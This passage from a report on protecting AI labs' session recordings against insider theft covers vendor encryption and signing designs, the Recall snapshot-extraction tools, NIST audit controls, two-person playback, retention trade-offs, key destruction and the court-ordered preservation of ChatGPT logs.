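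HashiCorp's description of Boundary's recording files doesn't include a step that encrypts the session's contents, and it describes the files as raw data that customers can read with their own tools. A lab should therefore assume that anyone who can download the files can read them, unless its own tests show otherwise. The encrypted keys make it look as though Boundary has encrypted the whole recording, and HashiCorp's *Data encryption in Boundary* adds to the confusion by describing the master key for recordings as one for "encrypting data" as well as checking integrity.

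For playback in Boundary, a central server called a controller fetches the recording through a worker, converts it and sends it to the viewer's browser. The controller doesn't handle the session's data during recording. Boundary can also convert a remote desktop recording into an ordinary video file for download, and a terminal recording into a format that free software can play.

### What a signature proves

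If an employee copies a checkpoint and then edits the recording to remove the copy command, the recording will no longer match its checksum. The employee can calculate a new checksum, but can't produce a valid signature for the changed list of checksums without the private signing key.

HashiCorp's *Validate the integrity of session recordings* explains how an investigator can check that a recording is intact. The investigator uses the KMS to decrypt the recording's keys, uses those keys to confirm that the public key is genuine, and checks the signature with the public key. They then recalculate the checksum of every file and confirm that every connection listed in the recording has its own folder, in case someone has removed one.

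The signature's protection also depends on who can use the master key. Boundary encrypts the private signing key with the master key and stores the encrypted key beside the recording. An administrator who could change files in the bucket and use the master key could alter a recording and sign the new version. The signature doesn't prevent someone from deleting the whole folder, though Boundary's list of sessions may show that a recording is missing.

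Playback can also be incomplete even when the signature is valid. HashiCorp warns that its terminal playback leaves out some settings that can change what a command does. Teleport gives a similar warning about users who disguise their commands or run them from a script.

Signing a recording doesn't keep it secret, because anyone who has the file can read it unless it is also encrypted. Okta signs recordings but doesn't encrypt them, and it recommends that customers store them in an encrypted bucket.

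### Why a stolen cloud login can open an encrypted bucket

Disk encryption protects against someone who removes a drive from a data centre. But while the server is running, the system decrypts files for any program or person with permission to read them. Similarly, the cloud provider decrypts files in an encrypted bucket for any user who requests them with the right permissions.

HashiCorp's *Configure Amazon S3 as a storage provider* lists the permissions that Boundary's account on Amazon's cloud needs, which include reading and deleting recordings. Customers who encrypt the bucket with a KMS key must also give the account permission to decrypt with that key. Anyone who steals the account's login can therefore read the recordings without breaking the encryption. Boundary reduces the risk by replacing the access key a customer enters with a new one that only Boundary knows, according to HashiCorp's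 *Session recording administration*.

The attacker who copied coding agents' sessions from Cursor's storage used a login of this kind. Fireworks needed to read the records, so its access key would have opened them whether or not the cloud provider encrypted the disks.

Twilio's *Encrypting your stored media* describes how customers of its video service can choose between the two kinds of protection. Normally, anyone with the customer's account credentials can get a decrypted recording. If the customer switches on envelope encryption and supplies a public key, only someone with the matching private key can watch the recording, and Twilio doesn't have that key.

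A lab that prefers the simpler encrypted bucket can still give one administrator permission to download files and another permission to use the key. A storage administrator who can't use the key will get an error instead of a recording. This separation fails if either administrator can change their own permissions. AWS notes that customers who manage their own KMS key also control its access rules and get a record of its use.

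### Encrypting before storage

Teleport can encrypt a recording before writing it to any disk, but the customer has to turn this on. Teleport's *Encrypted Session Recordings* describes two methods. The machine making the recording can encrypt it locally and upload it later, or it can stream the session live to a central program called the Auth Service, which encrypts it before storage. With either method, a storage administrator gets only encrypted files.

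By default, Teleport stores the master keys in its own database. An attacker who copied both that database and the recordings might be able to decrypt every recording, so a lab with valuable research has good reason to keep the keys in a KMS or a hardware security module instead.

Teleport's developers originally planned to decrypt recordings on the reviewer's computer. Under that plan, Teleport's central servers would never have needed access to the hardware holding the keys. But Teleport plays desktop recordings only in a web browser, and the developer known as eriktate acknowledged in the design discussion that the plan couldn't support this. In April 2025, eriktate moved decryption to the Auth Service, which lets reviewers play recordings in the browser. However, anyone who takes over the Auth Service may be able to read anything it can decrypt.

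The table compares Boundary, using a bucket that the cloud provider encrypts, with Teleport after a customer has switched on its encryption:

| Stage | Who can read a Boundary recording | Who can read a Teleport recording |
|---|---|---|
| During the session | Administrator of the recorder | Administrator of the recorder |
| Temporary file | Administrator of the recorder | Nobody without the key |
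| Stored recording | Storage administrator who may also use the bucket's key | Key administrator who also has the files |
| Playback | Viewer, and the administrator of the controller | Viewer, and the administrator of the Auth Service |
| Export | Anyone who gets the file | Anyone who gets the file |

No product in this comparison protects a session from the machine that records it, because the recorder must read the contents before it can encrypt them. For Teleport, the safest place to record is usually the server the researcher is using, which already has the data. Teleport considers recording at a shared gateway less secure, since an attacker who controls the gateway could see the traffic of everyone who uses it.

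The order of the steps can also affect whether a readable recording is stored on the recorder's disk. Akeyless' *RDP Recordings* describes optional encryption of a desktop recording after the software has turned it into a video, so a readable version presumably exists on the machine until then. The access software company Infisical has its gateway encrypt each event before saving it to disk. The gateway uploads events during the session so an administrator can watch live, and it keeps the encrypted copies if the connection fails.

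The recordings are therefore already encrypted when they reach the customer's bucket. Infisical's *External Storage* describes encryption by the cloud provider as an optional extra. A stolen login for the bucket wouldn't reveal the sessions, but a stolen login for Infisical might, because users with access can view and search recordings in its web interface.

Keeper Security decrypts recordings only in the viewer's vault, the encrypted store where users keep their passwords. An attacker could still read a recording on the viewer's computer.

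### Microsoft Recall before the redesign

Recall is a Windows feature that takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and makes the contents searchable. Microsoft built it for people who want to look up what they have seen, not for security teams, and it stores everything on the user's own PC. But it collects the same mixture of messages, documents and credentials as a session recorder in a lab.

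Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, and planned to release a preview on June 18. Researchers who examined it before then found that it stored its data in a form other programs could read. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, any app on the machine could extract the database. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah demonstrated this with TotalRecall, a tool that collected the data automatically.

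Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) described Recall's snapshots as encrypted, probably referring to disk encryption. This would have prevented someone who stole the PC while it was switched off from reading the disk. But once the owner logged in, Windows unlocked the files for the owner and for any malware running under the owner's account.

In the same June post, Microsoft promised to leave Recall off by default, require a check that the user was present, and encrypt the search index. On June 13 it abandoned the general release planned for the following week and decided to test Recall with volunteers first.

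### How the new version protects snapshots

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes a more thorough redesign in which each snapshot has its own encryption key. A security chip in the PC, called a Trusted Platform Module, protects the keys and ties them to the user's login.

Recall now decrypts snapshots inside an enclave, an isolated section of memory that even an administrator of the PC can't read directly. To search the snapshots, the user has to identify themselves through Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in with a face or fingerprint. The enclave then decrypts the material they ask for and sends it to the program that displays it. Permission expires after a while, and Recall limits how quickly a program can make requests.

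Users have to turn Recall on themselves. An employer's IT department can block it but can't enable it for them. A filter, on by default, is meant to leave out passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers, though Microsoft says only that it "helps reduce" how many of these Recall stores. Users can also exclude apps and websites, limit how long Recall keeps snapshots, and delete everything from a chosen period or app.

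Microsoft had its specialists test Recall's new design for months and hired an outside company to test it. The new version launched in April 2025, according to the student news site RubicOnline.

### What still leaked in 2026

In March 2026, Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded, which extracts data from the redesigned Recall. According to Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws*, the tool runs under the user's account, waits for the user to pass the Windows Hello check and then gets snapshots through the program that displays them. That program runs outside the enclave and has much weaker protection. The tool doesn't need administrator rights or break the encryption.

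Neowin reports that the tool can also retrieve the latest cached snapshot without a Windows Hello check. At an AI lab, even that one snapshot could show a table of experimental results.

PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes Hagenah on where he thought the fault lay: "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early." He had sent Microsoft a full report, with the tool's source code, on March 6. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Microsoft replied that the tool operates within Recall's documented security design. An attacker must already be running software as the logged-in user, and Microsoft doesn't count what the attacker does from there as a security flaw.

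Microsoft's 2024 description partly supports this reply. Microsoft described the display program as untrusted and outside the enclave, and explained that requested data would leave the enclave. But it also presented the time limit on access as a way to restrict malware that tries to "ride along" when a user logs in, which is what Hagenah's tool does. A user who reads that description could reasonably expect better protection against this, whatever Microsoft calls the problem.

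The redesign still made theft harder. In 2024, malware could copy the database at any time, whereas Hagenah's tool can get the full history only once the user opens Recall. The tool has nothing to take from people who never use Recall, and The BL:UF reported in September that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it.

Microsoft may be moving towards collecting less. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes a test app that lets users save and search selected content without automatic screen recording. But *Windows 11* (2026), an article on a German financial news site, reports that Microsoft apparently still plans to offer Recall more widely after making some changes.

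A lab that stores its recordings on a separate server avoids part of this problem, since malware on a researcher's PC won't find months of past sessions stored locally. But a computer that an investigator uses to watch recordings is vulnerable in much the same way as a PC with Recall. Malware on it could wait for the investigator to log in, then copy whatever they play or request other recordings they are allowed to see.

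### Copies made after decryption

Encryption doesn't restrict what an authorised viewer does with a recording. Keeper blocks the export of screen recordings but lets users download terminal sessions, which can contain complete code files. A viewer can also film the screen with a phone.

An exported recording loses the protection of the original. Teleport decrypts encrypted recordings when an administrator downloads them with its command-line tool, and Boundary's exported videos play in ordinary software. The downloaded file remains readable even if the lab later withdraws the administrator's access or destroys the master key.

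AI summaries and search indexes create readable copies of recorded content even if no one downloads the recording. A summary may contain the most valuable fact in an hour of recording, such as which change to the training data worked. Keeper says it encrypts its summaries. Teleport stores summaries alongside the recordings, but its instructions for encrypting recordings don't mention summaries.

Teleport's *Session Recording Search* explains that the search feature sends the summaries and users' queries to another recipient, a provider of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Search software compares these lists to find related sessions even when the words differ. The queries alone can reveal secrets. If an investigator searches for "copied the new data filter", the provider learns that the lab has a new data filter and suspects someone of taking it.

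Embeddings need protection, just like the text they came from. Microsoft encrypts Recall's embeddings and searches them inside the enclave because they may refer to private information in the snapshots. A lab could similarly run the summary and search models on its own machines and encrypt their output as carefully as it encrypts the recordings.

Teleport suggests testing its encrypted recordings by downloading the stored file directly and trying to play it. Playback should fail. A lab could also use a storage administrator's login to check whether any text in its summaries and search index is readable.

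## Who may watch a recording and how long it is kept

Encryption can prevent a thief who copies the storage from viewing the recordings, but anyone allowed to play a recording still sees whatever the researcher saw. A lab has to decide who may watch recordings and when to delete them. The main security standards give more guidance on preventing tampering than on limiting who can watch.

### What NIST requires for audit records

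The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must follow and private companies often choose to follow. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, has three sets of requirements, B, C and D, of which D is the longest. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* reproduces the SP 800-53 controls for audit records, the logs that show who did what on a system.

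| Control | What the organisation must do | FedRAMP sets that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9 | Protect audit records from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and alert staff when any of these happens | B, C, D |
| AU-9(4) | Let only chosen administrators manage logging | C, D |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving records, deleting them, or both | None |
| AU-9(6) | Give chosen administrators read-only access | None |
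| AU-11 | Keep records for a period that the organisation sets | B, C, D |
| AU-14 | Be able to record, view, hear or log the content of a user's session | None |

AU-14 is NIST's control for session recording. According to the copy of NIST's guidance in Open Security Architecture's *AU-14 Session Audit*, recordings can include keystrokes, websites visited and file transfers. The organisation decides who may record or view sessions and in what circumstances, and must consult its lawyers.

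A lab that follows AU-14 can capture sensitive details in its recordings, a problem the control does not itself address. SIMP's *Session Audit* describes how SIMP, software for securing Linux machines, meets the control with a terminal recorder. The recorder skips text that the terminal hides, such as a password typed at a login prompt, but *Session Audit* warns that the logs will still contain sensitive details.

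The options under AU-9 mostly protect records from dishonest administrators. Tenable's *Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, which copies NIST's text, explains that logging should have separate administrators because people with special access could switch off the logging of their own actions or alter the records. At an AI lab, the engineer who runs the research servers shouldn't also run the recorder.

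Read-only access has a similar purpose. myctrl.tools' *AU-9(6) Protection Of Audit Information*, which covers Canada's version of the control, gives the example of an administrator who deletes records to hide wrongdoing. But someone with read-only access can still learn a lab's training methods by watching a recording that shows them.

AU-9(5) requires dual authorisation, meaning approval by two people, for moving or deleting records but, again, not for viewing them. A lab could count exporting a recording as moving it, but an investigator could still watch the recording alone and take notes. A more general access control in the same catalogue lets organisations require two approvals for any action they choose, so a lab can apply it to playback.

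Organizations can still use the two-person and read-only options that FedRAMP omits. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025) lists both among the controls the department has added to its own rules.

### Requiring two people for playback

Suppose the recorder's software flags a session in which a researcher opened an unusual number of files. An investigator asks to watch 20 minutes of it and gives a reason. Someone outside the investigator's team approves the request. The system then decrypts only those 20 minutes, streams them without a download button, and revokes access at the end of the day.

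The number of requests determines whether this is practical. If 200 researchers each produce one recording per working day and software flags 2% of them, the second person has to consider four requests a day. At 10%, they would have to consider 20 a day and would probably start agreeing to everything.

The two people who approve access could conspire, so NIST's guidance, as reproduced in *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, recommends rotating the duty among staff. It also exempts emergencies in which waiting for a second approval could endanger the public or the environment. A theft in progress wouldn't normally qualify, but a lab may want its own exception for one. For example, a single investigator could open the recording immediately while the system alerts a second person, who checks the reason afterwards.

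Choosing an investigator is harder. Someone who knows little about training models may not recognize a suspicious experiment. A researcher could, but might learn another team's methods while watching. RAND recommends dividing research into compartments. Applied to recordings, this could mean giving each investigator playback rights for only a few projects and having them ask a researcher already on the project to explain a clip when necessary. That researcher might be the suspect's friend or accomplice, so the investigator would still have to make the final judgement.

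Labs don't always start from such narrow permissions. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. Its sources are five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. If a lab gave its recordings the same broad permissions as its code, employees could see colleagues' experiments as well as their programs.

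The same report says US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An insider could use a tool that searches session recordings in the same way, though this case doesn't involve such recordings. A lab that requires two approvals to play a recording should also require them for searches that return text or summaries.

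Software that reviews every session needs broader access than an investigator. If an AI system reads all 4,200 recordings each month, its service account can open all of them without anyone's approval. Anyone who stole that account's key would get around the two-person rule. The lab could run the reviewer on an isolated machine and allow it to read each recording only once and send out only a session number and a reason code. A written explanation would help investigators more but could contain a secret from the recording.

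The lab also needs a record of who watches the recordings, since investigators can misuse what they see. Recording the investigators' screens would create another copy of the research. A log of who watched which minutes, who approved it and when would give the lab most of the information it needs without containing the research.

### Minimum and maximum retention periods

AU-11 lets each organisation set its own retention period, provided it is long enough to support investigations and meet any legal requirements. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle card payments, requires them to keep audit logs for at least 12 months and to have the latest three months ready for immediate analysis, according to the text quoted in WithPCI's *10.5.1 Retain audit log history for at least 12 months*. According to the summary in The Art of Service's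 *PCI DSS 4.0 10.5.1*, the rule exists because intrusions often go unnoticed for a long time.

An AI lab's research servers don't normally handle card payments, so the rule wouldn't apply to them. PCI DSS sets the 12-month period for audit logs, which can be short entries such as "user 41 opened file X at 10:32". A security team that applied the same period to screen video would be keeping much riskier material.

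The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. It sets no fixed time limit. A session recording identifies the researcher and often the colleagues whose messages appear on the screen, so a lab with staff in the EU has to be able to justify its retention period. It might justify 12 months by showing that its investigations often need evidence that old.

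The GDPR protects people, though, not a lab's secrets. A lab that removed every name and face from a recording might be free to keep the rest, including the training methods, for years.

### What a longer archive exposes

This made-up example shows how the retention period affects different secrets. A lab records 200 researchers for 5 hours a day, 21 days a month, or 21,000 hours a month in total. One hour in 500 shows a credential.

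| | 30-day archive | 12-month archive |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of recordings | 21,000 | 252,000 |
| Hours that show a credential | 42 | 504 |
| Credentials that still work, if each lasts 12 hours | About 1 | About 1 |
| Credentials that still work, if none expires and nobody revokes them | 42 | 504 |

The third row is based on how often new credentials appear. The lab records two each working day, and each works for 12 hours, so on average about one is valid at any time during the working week. The other 503 in the 12-month archive are useless to a thief. Shortening the lifetime of credentials to 12 hours therefore protects them far more than cutting the archive to 30 days.

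A thief with lasting access to the archive could still use each new credential before it expired.

A lab can't set an expiry date on an algorithmic insight. If one recorded hour in 100 shows a useful result, the 30-day archive contains 210 such hours and the 12-month archive contains 2,520, twelve times as many. Some of those results lose value as other labs catch up. If an insight lost half its value every six months, the 12-month archive would be worth about seven times as much to a thief as the 30-day one.

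Deleting old recordings probably protects less than it appears to, because researchers reopen old notebooks and copy last year's settings into this month's experiments. The configuration of the lab's current model might appear on somebody's screen every day, so even a one-week archive could contain it. A short retention period mainly removes abandoned ideas, failed experiments and details that nobody has looked at recently. Deleting these is still useful, because they can save a competitor a lot of work.

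### Why investigators want old recordings

Investigators traced the March 2025 attack on GitHub users back to November 2024. A company that kept recordings for only 30 days would have deleted the evidence of the first step before anyone noticed the wider attack.

Research theft may take even longer to discover. A lab might suspect it only when a former employee's new company releases a model with familiar features. If the employee copied a method from the screen by hand, no file transfer would appear in the logs, and an old recording could be the only evidence of what they had opened.

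However, the lab risks theft for as long as it keeps the recordings. Most of the agent sessions stolen from Cursor's storage in 2026 dated from 2025. Cursor would have lost much less if it had deleted sessions after 30 days.

When a lab decides how long to keep recordings, how quickly it notices thefts therefore matters more than a standard figure such as 12 months. If it finds nearly all thefts within six weeks, keeping recordings from the third month to the twelfth adds a lot of exposure for a small chance of useful evidence. Few labs can know how quickly they notice thefts, because they can't count the ones they never found. They could roughly estimate it by staging thefts, such as by asking a trusted employee to copy a decoy file, and measuring how long the security team takes to notice.

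### Keeping the log and deleting the video

One compromise is to keep the content of a session for a short time and its metadata, such as the user, machine, start time and amount of data sent, for much longer. NIST says an audit record must contain the type of event, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. A lab can log all of this without saving the screen.

If a lab keeps metadata for a year and video for 30 days, an investigator could still discover after the video is deleted that someone had copied 140 gigabytes in March, but not that the same person had spent ten minutes reading an ablation table. This compromise therefore preserves evidence about checkpoints better than evidence about algorithmic insights.

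The lab can partly fix this by saving the video of any session that triggers an alert, with a separate deletion date for each investigation. That works only if the alert comes within the 30 days.

The lab also needs to check metadata before deciding to keep it for a year. A file named `new_data_filter_final` reveals something about the lab's research, and a logged command can contain a token. The lab could replace file and project names with numbers and keep the list matching numbers to names in a more restricted place.

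### Deleting recordings by destroying keys

Deleting a recording doesn't delete its backups. With envelope encryption, the lab can make every encrypted copy unreadable at once by destroying the master key that encrypts each recording's key.

The lab has to plan for this when it sets up its keys. If one master key protects the whole archive, destroying that key deletes everything. The lab could instead create a new master key for each project each month. When a project's March recordings reach their deletion date, the lab destroys the project's March key, and nobody can read those recordings again, even from a forgotten backup tape.

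If an investigator needs one recording from March, the lab must first decrypt that recording's key and re-encrypt it with a different master key. It can then destroy the March master key without losing the evidence.

After a lab destroys an encryption key, exported videos stay readable, and so do summaries and search indexes unless the lab encrypted them with the same key. A backup of the master key would undo the deletion. To check that the deletion worked, the lab should try to play a recording that used the destroyed key from its oldest backup, and the attempt should fail.

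This method also lets a dishonest administrator destroy evidence very quickly. A lab that requires two people to delete a recording should require two people to destroy a key, since the result is the same.

### Storage that nobody can change

Another of NIST's optional controls, AU-9(1), has organisations store audit records on write-once hardware. Some cloud services offer a similar software lock that prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Either method prevents an insider who copies a checkpoint from removing the evidence, even with an administrator's account.

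The lock also stops the lab from deleting material it recorded by mistake. Suppose the recorder captures a researcher's medical records, or the full design of an unreleased model, in an archive with a 12-month lock. The lab can revoke a leaked token, but it can't delete the medical records or the design until the lock expires.

Combining the lock with destroyable keys solves this problem but weakens the guarantee. The encrypted file stays in place, and the lab destroys its key if it has to remove the contents early. The evidence therefore lasts only as long as the key. An attacker who can't change or delete the file may attack the key service instead, so the lab still depends on the people who control the keys.

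### When a court overrides the deletion date

A lawsuit can also suspend a lab's deletion schedule by triggering a legal hold, which is a duty to keep records for a court case or investigation. In 2025, a legal hold required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Those were customers' chats, but a similar order could cover a lab's session recordings if they were relevant to a case.

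The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles in AI models, and other news organisations joined it. They wanted chat logs to show how ChatGPT reproduced their work. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. The news organisations renewed their request in May.

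On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions it was already keeping and that preserving them was out of proportion to the needs of the case. Wang refused on May 16. At the January hearing, Wang had described a user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If many people did this, the remaining chats would give a misleading picture, however many there were. Wang left the question of proportion open for a later hearing.

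At that hearing, on May 27, Wang told OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI appealed to the district judge a week later. In its filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the appeal on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright.

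### What the order covered and how it ended

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order suspended this for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for most business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts and answers.

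OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and said it would audit that team's access. The company could use the chats only to meet its legal obligations.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days. On October 9, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) recorded the agreement to end it. OpenAI still had to keep most of the chats it had already preserved, but no longer had to keep those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had listed, wherever the users were.

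A hold like this would quickly undo a short retention period. In the example above, the lab keeps 30 days of recordings, or 21,000 hours. After a 136-day hold, it would have about five and a half months of recordings, or 115,000 hours, and about 230 of those hours would show a credential. The lab also couldn't destroy the keys, because that would destroy the evidence.

It could still limit the damage by storing the held recordings separately, as OpenAI did, and encrypting them with keys that only the legal team can use. It could also ask the court to limit the order to the projects or dates in dispute. The release of European chats and the list of websites show that the two sides can agree on such limits, though in OpenAI's case this took more than four months.

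### From preserved logs to logs in other hands

A court can order a company to give records to the other side as well as preserve them. In November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The logs dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), so OpenAI had kept them in the ordinary course of business, not because of the preservation order.

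Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three protections that Wang had found sufficient for users' privacy. OpenAI would hand over 20 million logs instead of tens of billions, it would remove identifying details, and a court order would restrict how the news organisations could use the logs.

Removing identifying details would do little to protect the secrets in a research recording, because the recording would still show the training method. The lab would depend on the court's restrictions and on how well the other side's lawyers and experts secured the recordings. If the other side were a competitor, the lab would want a court order barring the competitor's own staff from viewing them.

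In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million "recently discovered" conversations (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). They came from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If a company doesn't know it has certain records, it can't delete them on schedule, and a court can order it to produce them once they are found.

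Deleting records also carries legal risks. US courts can penalise a company that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it expects a lawsuit, even if no judge has ordered it to keep them. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that the alleged destruction included ChatGPT logs. OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

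A lab that deletes its session recordings automatically needs a quick way to stop the deletion, ideally for one project or person at a time. It should also log what it deleted, when, and under which rule. Without that log, it may struggle to prove years later that a missing recording was deleted on schedule.
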